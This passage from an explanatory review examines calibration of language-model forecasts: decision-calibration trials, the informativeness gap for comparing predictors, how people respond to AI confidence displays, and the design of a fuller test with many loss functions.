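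The researchers also measured how much each task's user could gain from perfect recalibration, which is the CDL for one known user. This measure tracked the actual gains well, as expected, since it measures the gain that recalibration is meant to achieve. ECE mostly did not track them.

The study directly tests Zhao and colleagues' decision-calibration algorithm on four models and eight tasks. The algorithm improved the average result over uncorrected forecasts in 30 of 32 comparisons. Dirichlet calibration did better than decision calibration in 20 comparisons, worse in six and the same in six, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between test runs. Dirichlet calibration corrects the whole forecast, which was feasible here because most of the eight tasks had only a few outcomes. It failed with 1,000 outcomes in the 2021 image experiments.

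The trial is evidence that the algorithm can improve answers for a known user. Each task had only one loss function, and the trial compared the losses users incurred without testing whether they could predict those losses from the forecasts. The main guarantee of decision calibration, which covers many users at once, remains largely untested on language models.

### Which forecaster should a company offer?

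A company with several models must choose one without knowing all its users. ECE and the Brier score can disagree about which model is better. A forecaster who always announces 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time has a better Brier score than one who always announces 0.5, but a worse ECE (0.2 against 0).

Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, compare predictors by the *informativeness gap*, the most any user could gain on average by best responding to one predictor instead of the other. To keep the gap finite, they require each action's payoff to differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes. They prove that it is enough to check the ticket traders from the section on U-calibration.

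The gap has two values, one for each predictor's largest advantage over the other. For the two forecasters above, the 0-or-1 forecasts are up to 0.3 better for some traders, and the constant forecast is up to 0.2 better for others. If a predictor's largest advantage is zero, no user would be better off with it, so the company can safely offer the other one.

A perfectly calibrated forecast can be less useful than a miscalibrated one. In one of the paper's examples, a forecaster is certain and correct on 99% of days. On the other 1%, she says 49% when the true chance of rain is 51%, or the reverse. Every user does at least as well with her forecasts as with a perfectly calibrated forecast of 50% every day.

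Feng and colleagues tested four language models on weather and Bitcoin forecasts. In most comparisons, one model was at least as good as the other for every user, to within a very small tolerance. They highlight two pairs for which the gap showed a clearer difference than ECE and the Brier score did. The two scores disagreed on one pair, and both were nearly tied on the other. They also tried six common recalibration methods. Several reduced the ECE but made the forecasts less useful to some users in a substantial share of tasks. Binning can do this by giving the same probability to cases that had different probabilities in the original forecasts. Adding a penalty for this harm to the training objective reduced the harm, most clearly for temperature scaling.

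A company should still check which user threshold gives the largest gain, since it may be one that none of its customers has.

### Do people best respond to AI probabilities?

All these comparisons assume that users act on a probability as stated. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou give evidence against this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (2022). Hundreds of participants worked on four kinds of task with advice from an AI that displayed its confidence. Their final answers improved when the researchers made the AI look more confident than it was, which suggests that people gave its advice too little weight.

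Suppose a user moves every forecast halfway towards 0.5 before acting, and acts only if the result is above 0.7. If the true probability is 0.8 and the forecast is also 0.8, she treats it as 0.65 and fails to act when she should. A forecast of 0.95 would lead her to the right choice, but it would also cause a program that takes forecasts literally and has a threshold of 0.9 to act when it should not. One set of probabilities cannot suit both, even though calibrated forecasts would if both best responded to them.

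In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence made people's estimates more accurate.

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that confidence scores helped people judge when to trust an AI, but that this did not by itself improve the decisions they made with its help. They suggest that people also need knowledge that the AI lacks. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained a model to express confidence in a way that helped a simulated listener decide whether to accept its answers. Human participants then accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and about as many right ones. These studies measured accuracy,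 trust and acceptance, so we can learn little from them about people with very unequal stakes, such as the nursery owner and the vineyard owner.

### A fuller test

None of the experiments above tests an omnipredictor on a language model, and only Tomov and colleagues' comparison tests decision calibration directly. A fuller test could use several thousand questions with the same five possible outcomes, such as diagnoses. The model would give all its probabilities before it was shown any loss function. Researchers would correct the forecasts on earlier cases and test them on later ones, using a few hundred loss functions collected from real clinics or businesses.

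A test of decision calibration would compare the loss each user expected with the loss that user incurred, both under the user's own decision rule and under other users' rules. A test of omniprediction would compare a decision tree trained separately for each user with that user's best response to the shared forecasts, to see whether any tree did better. The baselines would be uncorrected forecasts, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration.

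With 10,000 test questions and losses between 0 and 1, chance typically shifts one user's average loss by at most 0.005. Among 500 users, the largest chance error should usually be below 0.02. The test could therefore detect fairly small failures for users on the list, but it could not rule out a worse failure for a user who is not on it.

A second stage would give the same forecasts to people, assign them different stakes at random and pay them according to their losses. Some would see only the probabilities, and others would also see the action that their stakes imply. Sun and colleagues' method of splitting regret would show how much of each group's regret came from errors in the forecasts and how much came from people's responses to them.
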